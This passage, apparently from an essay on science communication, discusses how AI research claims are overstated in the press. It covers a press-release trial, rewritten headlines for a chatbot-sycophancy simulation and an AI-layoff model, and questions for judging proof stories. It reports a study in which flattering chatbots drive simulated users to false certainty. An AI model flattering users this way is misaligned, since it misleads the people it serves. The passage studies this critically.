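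Changing assumptions one at a time can miss that changing them together reverses the result. In the simplest layoff example, automating a job saves 30 and removes 60 of demand, so the four firms together lose 30. If workers spend only 70% of their wages in the market, each automated job removes 42 of demand, and the firms still lose 12. If workers instead spend everything but recover 30% of their lost income, the numbers are the same. But if both are true, the loss of demand falls to 29.4, and the firms gain 0.6. Separate tests of the two changes would show only that the trap remains in each case.

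### What a result does not show

Some papers state plainly what they haven't established, but too late to help most readers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write in their discussion that their paper identifies a "structural vulnerability" rather than an active crisis, unless displacement outpaces workers' return to employment. Chandra and colleagues note near the end of the chatbot paper that they study only beliefs, while people with "AI psychosis" often also withdraw from their friends and spend excessive time with the chatbot. Either remark would fit in the abstract, where more readers would see it.

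Such a sentence should be specific. "Our model simplifies reality" is true of every model, so it doesn't help readers avoid misreading a particular result. "We did not test any real chatbot or user" would have prevented several of the headlines about the chatbot paper. Saltelli and colleagues also want experts to refuse requests for false precision, and they praise the American epidemiologist Anthony Fauci for telling a politician that "there is no number-answer to your question".

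Authors can also correct a paper after publication, as Turner and colleagues did with a footnote about what reward functions represent. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest surveys that look back over a field, remove exaggerated claims and replace humanlike names with sober ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues for a NeurIPS track devoted to refutations and critiques. None of this reaches people who have already read a headline. New readers may miss a footnote, so a dated note on the first page would work better.

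### A trial with press releases

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested whether news stories keep the careful wording of press releases. Nine British press offices sent in 312 draft releases about health research, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to receive one, both or neither of two suggested changes.

One change matched the headline and main claims to the evidence. If a study had found only a correlation, for instance, "wine increases cancer risk" became "wine may increase cancer risk." The other added a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect. Press officers could refuse either change. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories based on the releases.

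In the table, the middle two columns compare the randomly assigned groups. The last two compare releases by what they actually contained.

| What the news stories contained | Change suggested | Change not suggested | Release had the wording | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
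| A statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | Under 1% |

Among the randomized comparisons, only the difference in headlines was statistically significant, and it came from the releases assigned both changes. The trial had little chance of finding a larger effect, because many press officers were already writing cautiously and others rejected the suggestions. For studies that had found only correlations, 76% of final headlines were cautious when the researchers had planned to suggest rewording, compared with 70% when they had not.

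The differences in the last two columns are much larger, but those comparisons weren't randomized. Careful press officers may work for institutions that attract careful journalists, which could explain part of the gap in headlines. This explanation is less likely for the last row, because journalists almost never mentioned the limits of causal evidence unless the press release did. They probably took the statement from the release.

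Adams and colleagues also excluded simulations from the trial, so its findings may not apply to formal models. Journalists may treat "this was an observational study" differently from "this assumes a perfectly rational robot."

### What caution costs

The trial supports the complaint that people skip caveats. Four out of five stories left out the statement about cause and effect even when the release contained it, while cautious wording in the headline or main claim reached the news far more often. That is a good reason to put the most important condition in the main claim and use a separate caveat for what doesn't fit.

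There is less support for the fear that cautious authors lose attention. Journalists covered 55% of the releases for which the researchers had meant to suggest more accurate claims, and 55% of the others. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about nine percentage points to a gain of about six. Journalists covered 66% of releases that contained a statement about cause and effect and 52% of those that didn't, though the statement may not have caused the difference. Adams and colleagues also cite a parallel study in which caveats made researchers seem less confident without making readers less interested.

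NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for openness about limitations. But Lipton and Steinhardt point out that authors also respond to the press and investors, and that overworked reviewers may adopt a "check-list" mentality that favors formulaic papers. They accept that high standards can delay original work, and would rather researchers share an idea that breaks their rules than keep it to themselves. Sharing seems right for a warning about AI, since adding a condition takes minutes while a thorough sensitivity analysis may take months.

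Authors can hide a real warning by weakening the verb when they should add a condition. "May" suits a correlation that might have another explanation, but a theorem's conclusion is certain when its assumptions hold. "AI may be impossible to control" is therefore a poor summary of the containment proof, even though it sounds modest. "No program can detect harm in every possible program" is accurate without a hedge.

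Navaie argues that people should examine every claim that an AI is safe as though it were false, since some failures would be irreversible. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to release a system, but it doesn't justify describing an alarming theorem more loosely than a reassuring one. Readers need an accurate account of both to decide how much risk to accept.

### Two rewrites

The chatbot paper's title is *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. A more accurate title is only one word longer:

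> Chatbot Flattery Can Raise Simulated Users' Risk of False Certainty

"Simulated" makes clear that the study did not test people. "Raise" states the causal finding without implying that the risk is otherwise zero, since an honest chatbot misleads a few users by chance. "Can" is necessary because flattery lowers the risk for some users. The new title drops the word "ideal" because it misled many readers, though it no longer conveys the surprising finding that good reasoners are vulnerable.

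A one-sentence summary has room for the rates:

> In simulations, undecided users who completely trusted a chatbot became sure of a falsehood less than 1% of the time when it was honest and up to half the time when it flattered them. Users who understood its flattery became sure of a falsehood less than 2% of the time.

A journalist who quotes only the first half will still have told readers about the simulations and the complete trust.

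The London Economic's headline about the layoff model was *Economists publish mathematical proof that AI will destroy the economy*. The paper's illustrative numbers don't support a claim that drastic. Under these assumptions, AI costs 30% of a wage, and workers spend half their income in the market and recover 30% of any lost pay. At a wage of 60, automating a job saves a firm 42 and removes 21 of demand.

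Suppose there are so many firms that each ignores its own effect on demand, and that the cost of fitting AI into each further job rises steadily from zero. Each firm keeps automating until converting the next job would cost 42, the amount it would save. The average conversion cost is then 21, and each automated job also costs the firms together 21 in lost demand, so their gain per automated job is 42 − 21 − 21 = 0. They would have made the most money by automating half as many jobs. They end up no poorer than before they automated any, but the displaced workers are poorer.

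A headline and subheading could be:

> **AI layoffs could cost firms profits if workers don't find equal pay, economists argue**
>
> In a simple model, each firm keeps the savings from its own layoffs but shares the lost sales with its rivals

The phrase "cost firms profits" is true whether firms end up poorer than before or only poorer than if they had held back. The headline has 14 words, four more than the original, and mentions competition only in the subheading. An editor who needed to shorten it could cut "economists argue" and keep the condition.

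### Questions to ask of a proof in the news

Journalists and readers can check most stories of the "mathematicians prove" kind without following the mathematics:

1. Did the researchers study real people or AI systems, or only equations and simulations?
2. What has to be true for the conclusion to follow?
3. Which of those conditions are known to be false, and which has nobody measured?
4. What change would reverse the conclusion, and did the researchers try it?
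5. If the story contains a percentage or the word "most," what did the researchers count?
6. What would we see if the same thing were happening in the real world, and has anyone looked?

For example, one proof was announced as showing that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI." A reader who asked the second question would learn that the proof is about a checker that must judge every program correctly. From the fourth question, the reader would learn that the proof no longer applies if the checker may refuse some harmless programs.

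The questions work equally well on good news, such as Russell's statement that machines "will always defer to humans." The second question would reveal the conditions that the statement omits. With the last, a journalist would be asking whether anyone has found a real AI system that accepts shutdown because it is unsure what people want.
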